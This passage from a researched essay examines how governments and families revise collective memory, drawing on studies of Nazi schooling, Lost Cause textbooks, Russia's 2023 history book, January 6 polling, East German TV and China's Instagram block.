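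Nazi schools taught racial ideology in other subjects as well as in a weekly lesson on race. In one arithmetic exercise, pupils had to calculate the percentage of "aliens" from the numbers of Germans and Jews in the country. Children also had to join the Hitler Youth, whose training handbook devoted 45 of its 105 pages to racial ideology. To compare this with the effect of mass media, Voigtländer and Voth measured radio subscribers, cinema seats and Nazi party members per head in each town. None of the three predicted how much more antisemitic the Nazi-era children were than other people from the same town. Voigtländer and Voth concluded that schooling had probably been more effective than radio or film.

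The researchers reached that conclusion by ruling out other explanations. Every German child went to school, so they had no unschooled group for comparison and could not measure the effect of lessons directly. Someone born in 1939 had barely started school when the regime fell. Voigtländer and Voth reply that psychologists in several countries have found that children as young as five absorb hostility to outsiders, but a five-year-old may well absorb it from parents and neighbours. The study is strong evidence that growing up under the Nazis had effects lasting fifty years, but weaker evidence that teachers caused them.

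### From attitudes to events

Both studies measured attitudes rather than memories of events. A student can trust the local government and still know how many people died in the local mine, and an elderly German can dislike Jews and still give an accurate account of the Holocaust.

A few of the questions came closer to testing memory. Students who had used the new Chinese books were more likely to know that villages elect their heads. They had therefore retained facts as well as opinions, but this fact was about present-day institutions rather than past events. The German survey asked whether Jews were responsible for their own persecution, and 17 percent leaned towards agreeing. That is a judgment about a real event, so it is closer to reinterpretation than to replacement.

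No comparably careful study has tracked whether people who were taught a false account of a particular event in school still believe it in old age. The best substitute is a historical case in which the textbooks survive and pollsters have since asked people what they believe about the event.

### The Lost Cause

Eleven southern states left the United States in 1860 and 1861 to form the Confederacy, and they lost the civil war that followed. Historians overwhelmingly identify slavery as the main cause of the war, but defeated southerners soon developed an account in which they had fought honourably for states' rights, and slavery was a side issue and a fairly kind institution. This account became known as the Lost Cause after an 1866 book by the former Confederate Edward Pollard (discussed by Learning for Justice, an American teaching project).

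The campaigners included eyewitnesses to the war. By the 1890s, the United Confederate Veterans and the United Daughters of the Confederacy had committees reviewing schoolbooks across the South, according to Civil War Memory's *Long-Legged Yankee Lies* (2009). They wanted children to learn that Confederate soldiers had fought honourably. The eyewitnesses promoted this revised account because it flattered them, although living witnesses can also obstruct revision. Formerly enslaved people could have contradicted the account, but they had almost no influence over southern schools.

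In 1919 Mildred Rutherford, the Daughters' former official historian, wrote a checklist called *A Measuring Rod to Test Text Books*. According to the Library of Virginia, the checklist called on schools to reject any book that called secession a rebellion, said the war was about slavery, described slaveholders as cruel, glorified Abraham Lincoln or vilified the Confederate president, Jefferson Davis. Rutherford supported these rules mostly with quotations from northerners and quoted no Black people. The veterans asked librarians to write "Unjust to the South" on the title pages of books that failed, and their magazine printed monthly lists of approved and condemned titles. The Atlanta History Center's *Spreading Memory* recounts that the Daughters' local groups also tended cemeteries and lobbied for public holidays and shrines to Confederate soldiers.

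A change in purchasing rules gave these groups more influence. Between 1870 and 1930, most southern and western states replaced each district's choice of books with statewide lists. A publisher whose book was left off a list lost sales across the whole state, and a pressure group had only one committee to persuade. In *The Market for Stories*, Eliseeva and Aldighieri (2026) used language models to score 75,000 passages from 351 editions of school histories. They found that statewide adoption made coverage of the war 18.5 percent more favourable to the Confederacy, and that the change appeared five to ten years after each law. Some northern publishers also changed their books and sold them to schools in the West and Midwest. The education researcher Chara Bohan told Georgia State University that the southern portrayal of several figures from the period had become the national consensus by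 the 1930s.

Film also carried the account to adults. In *Reconciliation Narratives*, Esposito, Rotesi and colleagues worked out when each American county first showed *The Birth of a Nation*, a hugely popular 1915 film that presented the Lost Cause version. Because the film reached counties at different times, they could compare places before and after it arrived. They found that public discourse used more patriotic language after screenings. As with the textbooks, this is evidence about what people wrote and printed rather than what they remembered.

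In parts of the South, the books changed little over the following decades. Paglayan (2024), in *Education for Empowerment or Control?*, compared the main high-school history textbooks of Alabama, Indiana and California in 1955 and 1975, before and after the civil rights movement. Students judged every sentence about Black people against eleven questions, such as whether it minimised Black people's hardships, without knowing which state or year it came from. In 1955 around 60 percent of these sentences in all three states had racist content. By 1975 the share had fallen by 26 percentage points in Indiana and 27 in California, but not in Alabama, where officials appointed by the governor chose the books. Alabama's 1955 textbook called slavery "the earliest form of social security in the United States". The 1975 edition dropped that sentence but still taught that in medical care the slave was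 "better off than free laborers, white or black".

Southern schools therefore taught versions of this account for about eighty years. How many people believed it at any point is much less certain. Eliseeva and Aldighieri used Gallup polls from 1936 to 1945 to compare people who had grown up with the biased books with people who had not. In their preliminary results, the exposed group was about 20 percent more likely to approve of the Ku Klux Klan, a white supremacist organisation, and 30 percent less likely to support federal action against lynching. These results again measure attitudes rather than belief in the account, since nobody in those polls had to say why the war began.

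In a 2011 Pew Research Center poll, *What Caused the Civil War?* (Heimlich, 2011), 48 percent of Americans said that the war was mainly about states' rights and 38 percent said slavery. In a later YouGov poll, *What do Americans think about Civil War*, 28 percent chose states' rights and 56 percent slavery. By June 2026, the figures were 20 and 63 percent in YouGov's *Historical Figures and the Civil War* (2026). Some of the apparent decline in support for the states' rights answer since 2011 may come from differences between the two organisations' questions and samples, but one American adult in five still chooses the answer that Rutherford wanted children to learn.

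Schoolbooks cannot be the only reason. In the Pew poll, 60 percent of people under 30 chose states' rights as the main cause of the Civil War, more than in any other age group, while people over 65 mostly chose slavery. If people retained what their textbooks said, the pattern should have been the reverse. In *Nearly half of Americans identify states' rights as the primary cause*, the historian Edward Ayers found the result striking because virtually all American textbooks had emphasised slavery for decades. YouGov's earlier poll seems to have found the opposite age pattern. Young reports in *New Poll Examines How Americans Look at Civil War* that 35 percent of those over 65 chose states' rights, compared with 24 percent of those under 30. Because the two polls seem to conflict, we can infer very little from age about the effect of the old textbooks.

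Other evidence that commentators cite is less relevant. Axios' *Poll* (2024) treats a survey in which 52 percent of Americans supported preserving "the legacy and history of the Confederacy" as a sign that the Lost Cause remains popular. But someone could agree with that because they want to keep a battlefield museum open, and still know why the war began. Facing South's *Twisted Sources* (2019) calls textbooks the most effective tool of the United Daughters of the Confederacy. They may have been, but no study has separated their effect from that of monuments, holidays and family stories.

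### A textbook about a war still under way

The Lost Cause took decades to reach most schools, but Russia put its account of the invasion of Ukraine into a textbook within about eighteen months. In August 2023 the education minister presented new history books for the last two years of school with Vladimir Medinsky, an aide to President Putin who co-wrote them. Meduza's *Such unique times are rare in history* (2023) reports that the authors completely rewrote the chapters on the 1970s to the 2000s and added one on events since 2014, including a section on the "special military operation", the official name for the invasion. Pupils started using the books that September, according to DW.

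The account presents the war as a defence against the West. In a passage quoted in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Going down in history* (2023), it gives the West's goal as "to break Russia up and seize control of its resources". The book also revises older history. According to *Russia's History Textbook Rewrite Is a Bid to Control the Future* (2026), an opinion article in The Moscow Times, it describes Stalin's deportation of the Crimean Tatars as a resettlement that officials tried to make humane. It leaves out the antisemitism of Stalin's postwar campaign against "cosmopolitans". Teachers had previously chosen among several approved books, and this was the first universal history textbook since 1991. According to The World (2023), the minister told reporters that teachers' separate lesson plans had led to varied interpretations and confusion, and promised revised books for other years.

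So far researchers have studied only the content of Russia's 2023 history textbook. *Новый учебник истории России (2023) как инструмент государственной пропаганды* (2025) analyses its narratives about Ukraine and the West and finds that they match those of pro-government media. Claims about the textbook's effects on pupils are predictions. The Moscow Times article asserts that the government's memory campaigns will have a lasting impact. A commentator in NeMoskva (2023) argues the opposite, on the grounds that textbooks have not been pupils' main source of information for twenty years.

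The Chinese study weakens the commentator's argument. Peking University students had internet access and knew that the Party had a political interest in their schoolbooks, yet the books still changed their views. Repeating that study in Russia would be difficult because all regions introduced the new book at once, leaving none with the old books for comparison. Schools had also added patriotic classes after the invasion began, and many of the book's claims were already common in Russian media. A sudden difference between pupils who left school in 2023 and those who left in 2024 would be informative. But finding no difference would not show that the book was ineffective, because both groups had already heard much of what it says.

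The first pupils to use the book were about fifteen when the invasion began and remember it themselves. A better test of whether the account lasts will come in the late 2030s, when schools teach it to pupils born after 2022.

### Why some accounts last

Of the factors that may help a taught account last, the best supported is its fit with what people around a child already believed. Voigtländer and Voth compared modern survey answers with how each German district had voted between 1890 and 1912, when several parties campaigned mainly against Jews. In the third of districts where those parties had done worst, about 2 percent of people surveyed were committed antisemites, compared with nearly 8 percent in the third where they had done best. Nazi rule increased the difference. They estimate that people born in the 1930s were about four percentage points more likely to be committed antisemites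 than others from the same town if the antisemitic parties had won no votes there, and about eight points more likely if the parties had won 10 percent. The Lost Cause had a similar advantage among white southerners, who had strong reasons to prefer it.

Age at exposure probably matters too. Germans who were already adults in 1933 heard the same speeches and saw the same films as the children, but people of that generation held less extreme views when surveyed decades later than those who had been children. The Chinese students used their textbooks between about fifteen and eighteen, an age at which many psychologists think political views begin to settle. Neither study compared children and adults who were taught the same material, so neither measures how much less an adult would have absorbed.

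Exams make students learn an account, but not necessarily accept it. In China the government changed the university entrance exam to match the new textbooks, including the passages on the environment, but students' attitudes to the environment did not improve. Science students, for whom the politics exam counted much less, changed their views of officials about as much as other students did. Exams may have mattered mainly because they made teachers follow the textbooks.

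Repetition is the hardest of these influences to assess. A white child in Georgia around 1920 might meet the Lost Cause in a history lesson, on a public holiday, at a soldiers' cemetery and at the cinema, and no study can isolate the effect of each additional exposure. Judging by the German figures for radio and cinema, extra exposure seems to add little once everybody has heard the message. Repetition by other people may matter more, since it can continue after a government stops teaching the account. In German towns where the children of the 1930s had become most extreme, Voigtländer and Voth found more antisemitism even among people born after 1975. Older residents had presumably passed it on, as other families passed on memories the authorities wanted forgotten.

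## Can an event that millions watched be reinterpreted where the press is free?

On January 6, 2021, thousands of Donald Trump's supporters marched on the US Capitol, where Congress was confirming that he had lost the presidential election to Joe Biden. Hundreds broke in, and rioters injured about 140 police officers. Television showed the attack live, and security cameras, police body cameras and the rioters' own phones recorded much of the rest. In YouGov's *January 6th Capitol Takeover*, a survey of 1,096 Americans in December 2024, 64 percent said they had watched at least a little of the live coverage. Federal prosecutors later brought nearly 1,600 criminal cases.

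An American president cannot stop newspapers from printing what happened during the attack, and he has no national textbook in which to teach another version. Anyone who doubts an official account can watch the videos. Pollsters began asking about the attack the same month, so we know roughly what people thought before they had much time to change their minds.

### What the government did

On January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump granted clemency to everyone charged over the attack, including people who had beaten officers with flagpoles. He said he was ending a "grave national injustice" and beginning "national reconciliation", according to The Washington Times (2026). A pardon cancels a punishment without denying the crime, so he could have forgiven the rioters without changing the account of what happened. But within about a week, the Justice Department also took its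 searchable database of the cases off its website, the non-profit news organisation ProPublica reported.

On the fifth anniversary of the Capitol riot, in January 2026, the White House published its own history of the day. According to CBS News' *New White House webpage rewrites history of Jan. 6 Capitol riot*, officials described the crowd as "peaceful patriotic protesters" and accused the Capitol Police of provoking them with tear gas and rubber munitions. They left out officers' testimony to Congress about the violence, which one officer called "a war scene". They also wrote that an officer had "murdered" Ashli Babbitt, a rioter shot while climbing through a broken window near the House chamber. The Justice Department had closed its investigation of that officer in 2021, and an internal police inquiry had found the shooting lawful, according to Axios' *White House re-litigates Jan. 6*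 (2026).

In May 2026 the Justice Department deleted news releases about charges, guilty pleas, verdicts and sentences in the January 6 cases. After a journalist remarked that it was doing this "quietly", the department replied that there was "nothing 'quiet' about it", according to the Associated Press article *Trump's Justice Department purges website of January 6 criminal cases news releases*. The department called the releases "partisan propaganda". It said that the Biden administration had persecuted people for political reasons and that it was making amends to them.

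The department's complaint has some basis. A news release is a prosecutor's own account of a case, and some of the sentences look uneven. ProPublica describes a Kentucky man who got eight years for helping to push over a metal barrier, which injured an officer, while others in the same group got much milder sentences. But many of the deleted releases reported things that prosecutors had not decided alone. A jury convicted Thomas Webster, a former New York policeman, of attacking an officer with a metal flagpole, and other defendants admitted their crimes in court. *Trump DOJ mass-deletes info on Jan. 6 riot cases* (Dreisbach, 2026) quotes the department's statement, which does not identify an error in any release. By the test of how people treat evidence, the deletion was revision, because officials who wanted to correct the record could have gone through the cases, kept the sound releases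 and published what was wrong with the rest.

Brendan Ballou, who prosecuted some of the cases, told Dreisbach that officials who get people to forget or condone January 6 can "convince people to accept any attack on democracy". Ballou has a stake in the dispute because he now represents two police officers who are suing to block a $1.776 billion compensation fund that might pay rioters. His claim is also an untested prediction.

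"Forget" is also an odd word for some of what the administration has done, such as publishing a web page about the riot on its anniversary. That same day, though, the White House complained about the media's "continued obsession" with the event, in a reply quoted in Axios' *Five years after Jan. 6 riot, few repercussions and even less agreement* (2026). The administration seems to be trying both to replace the memory of the riot and to suppress it, and the suppression is going badly. Copies of much of the deleted material survive outside the government, and the deletions made news.

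### Opinion softened first

CBS News' *4 years later, Republicans' disapproval of Jan. 6 attack continues to soften* reports the longest series of comparable polls. The share of Republicans who strongly disapproved of the attack fell from 51 percent in January 2021 to 30 percent in December 2024, though a large majority of Americans, including many Republicans, still disapproved at least somewhat. CBS first noticed the softening within months of the attack.

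The whole decline came before the pardons, the web page and the deletions, so none of them can have caused it. Pollsters do not seem to have repeated the question in 2026, so it is unclear whether these official acts have moved opinion further.

Trump kept speaking publicly during his four years out of office, and many Republican politicians and broadcasters were playing down the violence, so we can't conclude that opinion softened by itself. The Christian Science Monitor's *Four years after Jan. 6 Capitol riot, polls show some attitudes softening* (2025) gives two explanations. Mike Hanmer, who directs polling on the subject at the University of Maryland, thinks Trump persuaded people that he and his supporters were the ones under attack. Sam Chen, a Republican strategist, thinks people grow more forgiving with time.

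If the passage of time, Chen's explanation, accounted for the whole change, Democrats should have softened too. They may have, since early YouGov polls, which the British website UnHerd reported in 2023, found approval of the takeover rising slightly even among Democrats. But in December 2024, 76 percent of Democrats still strongly disapproved, compared with 32 percent of Republicans, and it is hard to see why time would soften one party so much more than the other. Hanmer's explanation fits that difference better, although no poll can separate the two effects.

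Some of the decline may also come from people leaving the party rather than changing their minds. Suppose that 51 of 100 Republicans strongly disapproved in 2021, and that 15 of those 51 were so disgusted that they stopped calling themselves Republicans. Strong disapproval in the party would then be 36 out of 85, or 42 percent. That would account for nine of the 21 points of decline, even though nobody's opinion of the riot had improved.

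Polls of the whole population don't have this problem. In YouGov's early polls, the share of all Americans who disapproved fell from 81 percent in 2021 to 64 percent in January 2023, while the share who approved rose from 9 to 20 percent. So some people did change their minds. The apparent partial recovery in December 2024, when 72 percent disapproved and 14 percent approved, may partly reflect a change in the question. YouGov asked about "the Trump supporters taking over the Capitol building" in an earlier round of its *January 6th Capitol Takeover*, and about "people who took over" it in the later one. Someone who believes that left-wing activists stormed the Capitol can condemn those "people" without condemning Trump supporters.

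### Changed judgments and changed beliefs

People can change their judgment of an event without changing their beliefs about what happened. An example is the resident of Almery who still remembers the chains but now excuses the ferry's owner. Most of the January 6 polls measure judgments such as disapproval, but commentators often describe the results as if they measured factual beliefs.

A few poll questions deal more directly with what happened. In December 2021, the University of Maryland and The Washington Post asked whether the people who entered the Capitol were mostly violent, mostly peaceful or equally both. According to the Oregon television station KTVZ, 78 percent of Democrats and 26 percent of Republicans said "mostly violent". The University of Maryland reported that slightly fewer Republicans chose that answer when the pollsters repeated the question two years later.

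UMass Amherst asked people to pick as many words as they liked to describe the day. In 2023, about half of the respondents chose "riot" and about half chose "protest", so some people must have chosen both. Choosing "protest" does not amount to denying the violence, and words like these express a judgment of the event as well as a description.

| Question, and who asked it | First answer | Later answer |
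|---|---|---|
| Strongly disapprove of the attack (CBS News) | 51 percent of Republicans, January 2021 | 30 percent, December 2024 |
| Punishments are fair or not harsh enough (University of Maryland) | 64 percent of Republicans, December 2021 | 55 percent, December 2023 |
| "Insurrection" describes the day (UMass Amherst) | 48 percent of Americans, April 2021 | 41 percent, January 2023 |
| "Protest" describes the day (UMass Amherst) | 70 percent of Republicans, April 2021 | 74 percent, January 2023 |
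| Rioters were "mostly violent" (University of Maryland) | 26 percent of Republicans, December 2021 | Slightly fewer, December 2023 |

The largest change is on a question of pure judgment. Republicans' answers to the questions closer to fact changed much less, but mainly because they had little room left to change. UMass Amherst found that 70 percent of Republicans already chose "protest" about 100 days after the attack. The parties seem to have settled on different descriptions of the day within a few months, and Republicans' judgment of it then softened over several years.

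New evidence changed these descriptions as little as later spin did. In 2022 a House committee held televised hearings and published its findings on Trump's part in the attack. Over that period, the share of people who held Trump responsible stayed at 44 or 45 percent in UMass Amherst's polling. In the 2023 poll, 26 percent of Republicans mainly blamed the Capitol Police and 24 percent the Democratic Party. Three years later, the White House used its page to blame the Capitol Police and Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker of the House in 2021. This gave official approval to accounts that half of Republicans already favoured.

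YouGov's December 2024 survey addressed the facts most directly by asking which groups had taken part. Only 52 percent of Republicans said that Trump supporters had, even though so many people had watched the event. Respondents could name several groups, and 47 percent of Republicans named Trump's opponents, 43 percent Antifa (a loose movement of left-wing activists) and 41 percent the FBI. About one Democrat in five also named Antifa.

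Some of these beliefs are probably weaker than they look. A person who says the FBI was "involved" may mean that it planned the attack or only that it had informants in the crowd. In another University of Maryland poll, which the Maine newspaper Sun Journal reported, a quarter of Americans said it was probably or definitely true that the FBI had instigated the attack. But only 11 percent of the public said there was solid evidence for it, and another 13 percent called it a suspicion.

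The wording of a question can also change poll results as much as several years of public argument. Amiri (2022), in *Despite brutal video, only GOP minority say 1/6 very violent*, reported that about four in ten Republicans remembered the attack as very or extremely violent, within weeks of the poll in which only 26 percent called the people who entered the building "mostly violent". A Republican could consistently say that the attack was very violent and that most of the people in it were not. Comparing the two pollsters' figures would wrongly suggest a large change in memory, so only repeated questions belong in the table.

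### Misremembering without a ministry

People can revise their own past without a government or party prompting them. The German psychologist Philipp Sprengholz and his colleagues showed this with the Covid pandemic, in studies published in *Nature* in 2023. *Learning from the past?* (Sprengholz, Henkel and colleagues, 2023) summarises the results. In 2020, the researchers asked people in Germany how risky they thought the virus was and how much they trusted science and the government. At the end of 2022, they asked the same people what they thought now and what they had answered in 2020. They could then compare each person's memory with their earlier answer. The January 6 polls don't allow this comparison because they mostly question new people each time.

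Vaccinated people tended to overestimate how worried they had been and how much they had trusted science, while unvaccinated people tended to underestimate both. These errors of memory were largest among people whose vaccination status was an important part of their identity.

Suppose two Germans both rated the danger at 4 out of 7 in 2020. By 2022, one has had three vaccinations and remembers saying 5, while the other has refused them all and remembers saying 3. Although they agreed in 2020, each now remembers having disagreed with people like the other from the start. A pollster who averaged their recollections would get 4, the right answer, and would wrongly conclude that nobody's memory had changed.

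Ordinary forgetting would not push the two groups apart like this. Sprengholz and colleagues also found that people made smaller errors when they could earn a substantial sum for remembering correctly, so they could still recall at least part of the truth. Without that incentive, either they had not tried hard to remember or they had given the answer that suited their side. The same may apply to some of the Republicans who told YouGov that Antifa was at the Capitol, since they were not paid for correct answers.

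Participants in the German studies were recalling their own past opinions, so the results bear most directly on judgments. It is easier to misremember how frightened one was than who broke a window. Sprengholz and colleagues do cite an experiment by Calvillo, Harris and Hawkins that also found a partisan bias, in false memories of misinformation about the Capitol riot. The German results suggest that a Republican who strongly disapproved of the attack in 2021 and no longer does may sincerely believe that he never minded it much. Researchers could check this by asking people surveyed in January 2021 what they remember saying.

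The people whose memories were most distorted also held the most extreme views of how governments had handled the pandemic, in either direction. It isn't clear whether anger at the government distorts memory or distorted memory feeds the anger.

### Several stories about one day

Most Republicans do not agree on the White House account of January 6, 2021, which suggests that it has not become the common memory, even within their party. When YouGov asked what kind of day it had been for America, only 7 percent of Republicans called it good or great, while 38 percent said it was neither good nor bad and 39 percent called it bad or tragic. Among Democrats, 76 percent called it bad or tragic. Republicans who did not condemn the day were more likely to treat it as unimportant than to praise it.

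The alternative stories also contradict one another. On the White House page, the rioters are patriots whom the police provoked. In other versions they were Antifa activists or worked for the FBI, which would mean that Trump pardoned his own enemies. A party in which large numbers believe each of these stories is more like Almery after the flooding in the first section's table, with its stories of a storm, a bomb and a drunken captain, than like a town that has learned one replacement account.

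The pardons, too, seem to have persuaded few people. In December 2024 the University of Maryland and The Washington Post found that two-thirds of Americans opposed pardoning the rioters, while almost two-thirds of Republicans were in favour. After Trump issued the pardons, the polling organisation PRRI found that 68 percent of Americans opposed them and 63 percent of Republicans were in favour. The pollsters and the questions differed, so a change of a few points could have gone unnoticed, but a large one would probably have shown up.

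Republicans' answers depended heavily on whether a question mentioned violence. States United's *Across Party Lines, Americans Oppose Pardons for Jan. 6 Violence*, based on a survey taken the same month, reports that most Republicans opposed pardons for violent offences such as assaulting police officers. Many Republicans who favoured pardons in general were presumably thinking of people who had entered the Capitol without violence. That is a selective memory of the day, but people who hold it still think beating a police officer is wrong, and reminding them that it happened can change their answer.

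Both sides now hold their own commemorations. The radio station WZID reported that Democrats marked the fifth anniversary by reconvening the House investigating committee at the Capitol. Enrique Tarrio, a former leader of the far-right group the Proud Boys, called on people to retrace the rioters' route in honour of Babbitt and others who had died, and more than 100 came.

Living witnesses have not settled the matter either. Desjardins, Lane and Midura, reporting for the American broadcaster PBS, interviewed Pamela Hemphill, an Idaho grandmother who joined the mob, filmed it and served two months in prison. She says that of course it was violent, and she refused Trump's pardon. Trump's supporters turned on her and some of her family disowned her, though she should be an ideal witness for persuading Republicans, because she was on their side and has nothing to gain. Unlike people in China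 who remember the killings of 1989 and have to whisper about them, Hemphill can speak on national television, but many of the people she most wants to reach don't believe her.

Republican politicians are also divided, though fewer say so than in 2021. Senator Susan Collins, who was in the chamber, told reporters she disagreed "completely" with the White House's claims about the police. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, mostly tried to avoid the subject, according to the public broadcaster OPB.

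One of the two main accounts could still win eventually. Stephanie McCurry, a historian at Columbia University, told Desjardins and colleagues that this happened with Reconstruction, the period after the American Civil War. The Ku Klux Klan's version began as crude partisan propaganda, then appeared in film and scholarly history, and became the standard account until the civil rights movement displaced it. She finds the present case more dangerous in one respect, because the president promotes one of the accounts and treats agreement with it as a test of loyalty. But the Klan's version needed historians to adopt it, and there is little sign so far that they will adopt the White House's.

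Democrats are about to regain power in Congress, and they intend to make Trump's last two years "a constant reminder" of his part in the attack, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Legacy of January 6 to Follow Trump to the End* (2026). They will certainly keep their account in circulation, but they will probably convert few people who hold the opposing one, judging by how little the 2022 hearings changed views of who was to blame.

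## What makes official revision fail?

Americans can watch footage of January 6, but it has not ended the dispute over what happened. In East Germany in 1989, ordinary West German news bulletins turned viewers against their own state television within weeks. A true report evidently damages an official account more in some circumstances than in others, and a few studies help show which circumstances matter.

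### A second version of the evening news

East Germany's communist government heavily censored its own television, but most households could pick up uncensored West German channels. According to Loughborough University's *TV in the GDR*, officials campaigned against west-facing aerials in 1961 but tolerated the broadcasts because they feared how people would react to jamming. Only a few areas, mainly the far north-east and the district around Dresden, were out of range.

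In the summer of 1989, large numbers of East Germans began leaving for the West through Hungary. In *Sometimes Less Is More* (2019), Gläßel and Paula asked whether people who could compare West German reports of this exodus with the state's version came to think worse of state news. They matched 17,551 ratings of East German state media, taken from weekly surveys, to a daily record of what West German news programmes were covering at the time, and compared respondents in places with and without Western reception.

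Cantoni and colleagues used the same double comparison to study Chinese textbooks, with new books in place of Western reception. Any effect appears as an extra fall in ratings among people within range of Western broadcasts when West German news covered the exodus. The result would be misleading only if something else had upset those viewers, and no one else, in those same weeks.

Viewers who could watch both versions turned strongly against state news when it censored the emigration crisis. Independent checkers at the University of North Carolina later reproduced the study's tables and figures. But the respondents were rating television coverage of a current event, and nobody tested their memories. The study shows how an official source loses credibility, which probably makes its later accounts of the past harder to believe.

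Researchers disagree about whether West German television weakened support for the East German government in calmer times. Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, used formerly classified surveys and the same gaps in reception, and found that people who could watch Western channels were happier with their lives and more supportive of the government. *Media Effects*, a summary of the study, attributes this to people watching mostly for entertainment. Friehe, Müller and Neumeier (2020), in *Media's role in the making of a democrat*, found that people with access were less loyal. Both studies depend on how similar the areas with and without reception were to begin with. Gläßel and Paula's result depends less on this similarity because it rests on changes from week to week, and it is compatible with either finding. Someone could enjoy Western crime series for years and still be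 furious at an East German newsreader who ignored an exodus they had just watched on a Western channel.

Angry viewers did not necessarily become protesters. East German media first ignored the demonstrations of 1989 and then blamed them on a few "antisocial thugs", while West German television showed what was happening. In a study introduced by The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011), Holger Lutz Kern concluded that these broadcasts did not spread the revolution, contrary to what many people have assumed. Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern later also reported finding no evidence that the broadcasts had spread it. Meyen and Scheu also question whether Western media can be credited with the fall of the Berlin Wall.

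East Germans heard an alternative to the official version of events in their own language, on channels they already watched. They didn't have to seek it out, unlike the Beijing students who received uncensored internet access and mostly ignored foreign news. East Germans also seem to have trusted what they heard, whereas many Republicans discount mainstream reporting on January 6.

### Blocking something people already use

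A government can accidentally send people to a rival source by banning something they enjoy. On September 29, 2014, a few days into large protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram, reportedly because it was worried about pictures of police using tear gas.

Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, collected Instagram posts tagged with a location in mainland China. After China blocked Instagram, users there needed a VPN to post. The number of people posting each day in the sample fell from 6,368 to 3,376, which was 53 percent of the earlier number. An app called VPN Express rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China.

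The VPNs also gave access to every other blocked site. New Twitter accounts from China increased by more than 600 percent that day. The new users were not dissidents, and almost 80 percent of the first accounts they followed belonged to entertainers, artists or athletes. But by their second day they were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users did. Views of the political pages that China blocked on Chinese-language Wikipedia also jumped, and pages about the 1989 crackdown were among those that gained most. Wikipedia's counts include readers outside China, but longtime VPN users had no particular reason to look up 1989 that week.

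Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. People who wanted their photographs back incidentally gained access to everything else that was blocked. This differs from the better-known Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something makes people curious about it. Here, interest in Instagram itself fell by about half.

Hobbs and Roberts estimate that 8 to 16 million people crossed the firewall to stay on Instagram, but most of them seem to have read little about politics. The blocked Wikipedia pages gained about 160,000 views on the first day, or one or two for every hundred of those people. That fits Chen and Yang's finding that few students with free access looked for censored news, although a small share of several million people is still a large number.

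Some of the effect lasted. Hobbs and Roberts looked at the Chinese-language Twitter users who mentioned Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident and Nobel laureate, when he died in July 2017. About three times as many of them had joined in the week after the Instagram block as in an average week before it. Total sign-ups had risen about sixfold after the block, so each person who joined then was roughly half as likely to mention Liu as someone who joined before it.

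A careful censor can avoid most of this. Hobbs and Roberts expect a gateway effect only when a block is sudden, people have no good substitute for what they lost, and they are unlikely to be punished for evading the block. The Chinese government slowed Google for about four years before blocking it outright in 2014, which gave users time to move to Chinese alternatives. VPN companies began to report disruption in the months after the Instagram block, though it is unclear whether the government was responding to the new users.

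Emergencies can raise demand for blocked information even without a new ban. *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) found that people who bypassed the firewall during the pandemic also came across political material unrelated to the virus. A government has less control over when an emergency happens than over when it imposes a ban, and it is most likely to impose a sudden ban during an emergency.

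### What families pass on

When an event is too old for anyone to have filmed it on a phone, the account that competes with the official one often comes from a relative. In 1944, after the Soviet Union retook Crimea from Nazi Germany, it accused all Crimean Tatars, a Muslim people native to the peninsula, of collaborating with the Nazis and deported them to Uzbekistan. Seventy years later, the political scientists Noam Lupu and Leonid Peisakhin surveyed victims' families. According to Wang's *How has Tiananmen changed China?*, they found that the families were hostile to Russia and took a more active part in politics, even though the Soviet Union no longer existed.

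Many Russian families forgot parts of their history from the same decades. Duprat-Kushtanina (2013), in *Remembering the repression of the Stalin era in Russia*, studied some 30 families and found that many had blanks in their histories, mostly from the Stalin period. Having a relative in the camps could ruin a family's standing, so people changed their surnames, destroyed letters and photographs, and stopped mentioning the person who had disappeared. When the last eyewitnesses died without telling anyone, these parts of the family's history were lost or survived only in vague fragments.

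The authorities also made it difficult to talk about the camps. Slade (2024) notes in *Who recounts the Stalinist past?* that released prisoners had to promise not to discuss the camps and faced further punishment if they did. Officials barred them from living in certain places, so many could not return to the people who had known them. Slade and two colleagues held 16 discussion groups in four Russian cities between 2019 and 2020, each after a visit to a museum with an exhibition on the camps. One elderly woman said her grandmother had dictated her story in a whisper in about 1982, almost thirty years after Stalin's death. In another family, the children learned of their father's conviction only after he died.

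The way the Soviet state assigned guilt probably explains much of the difference between the Tatars and these Russian families. It accused the Tatars as a people. A Tatar grandmother in Uzbekistan had little reason to feel ashamed in front of Tatar neighbours, who had all been deported too, and she could hardly explain why the family lived there without mentioning the deportation. A Russian whose husband had been arrested as an "enemy of the people" lived among neighbours who might think he deserved it. She could protect her children by saying nothing, and a family that changed its surname looked like any other Russian family.

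Some of what Slade's groups said fits this explanation. The cause of repression they named most often, especially in Tomsk, a Siberian city where many deportees ended up, was the campaign against peasants whom the state classed as rich, which deported whole families together. But that may only reflect how many deportees there were. The Tatars also differed from Russians in other ways, since they had a homeland to return to and political leaders who campaigned for it. Comparing Russian families deported alone with families deported as a village would be more informative.

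The two bodies of research also measured different things. The Tatar survey found inherited attitudes, while Duprat-Kushtanina looked for missing stories, and a family can pass on attitudes without stories. A woman in Slade's groups grew up knowing nothing about the repression, but said of her family's fear that "it lives in me". Similarly, a young Tatar's hostility to Russia does not show that they could describe what happened in 1944. The survey could also easily have missed descendants who had stopped calling themselves Tatars, who were perhaps the most likely to have forgotten.

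Stories that survive may no longer accuse anyone. Relatives reinterpreted the past without state direction because they wanted to give their grandchildren a story they could be proud of. When Slade's participants said who had told them about something the teller had lived through, the source was a grandmother in 64 percent of cases. Many of these grandmothers mixed the bad parts with fond memories of Soviet life. A young man in Moscow, whose father's older relatives had all been deported, was baffled that they still called the Soviet Union the best country. Participants also said more about relatives who had escaped arrest than about those who had suffered, using an average of 130 words for an escape and 86 for a family driven off its farm. One man said his great-grandfather, a clergyman, had moved to a place where nobody knew him and become a labourer, and "thanks to that" the family had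 no repression in its past. Most historians would count his flight as part of the repression.

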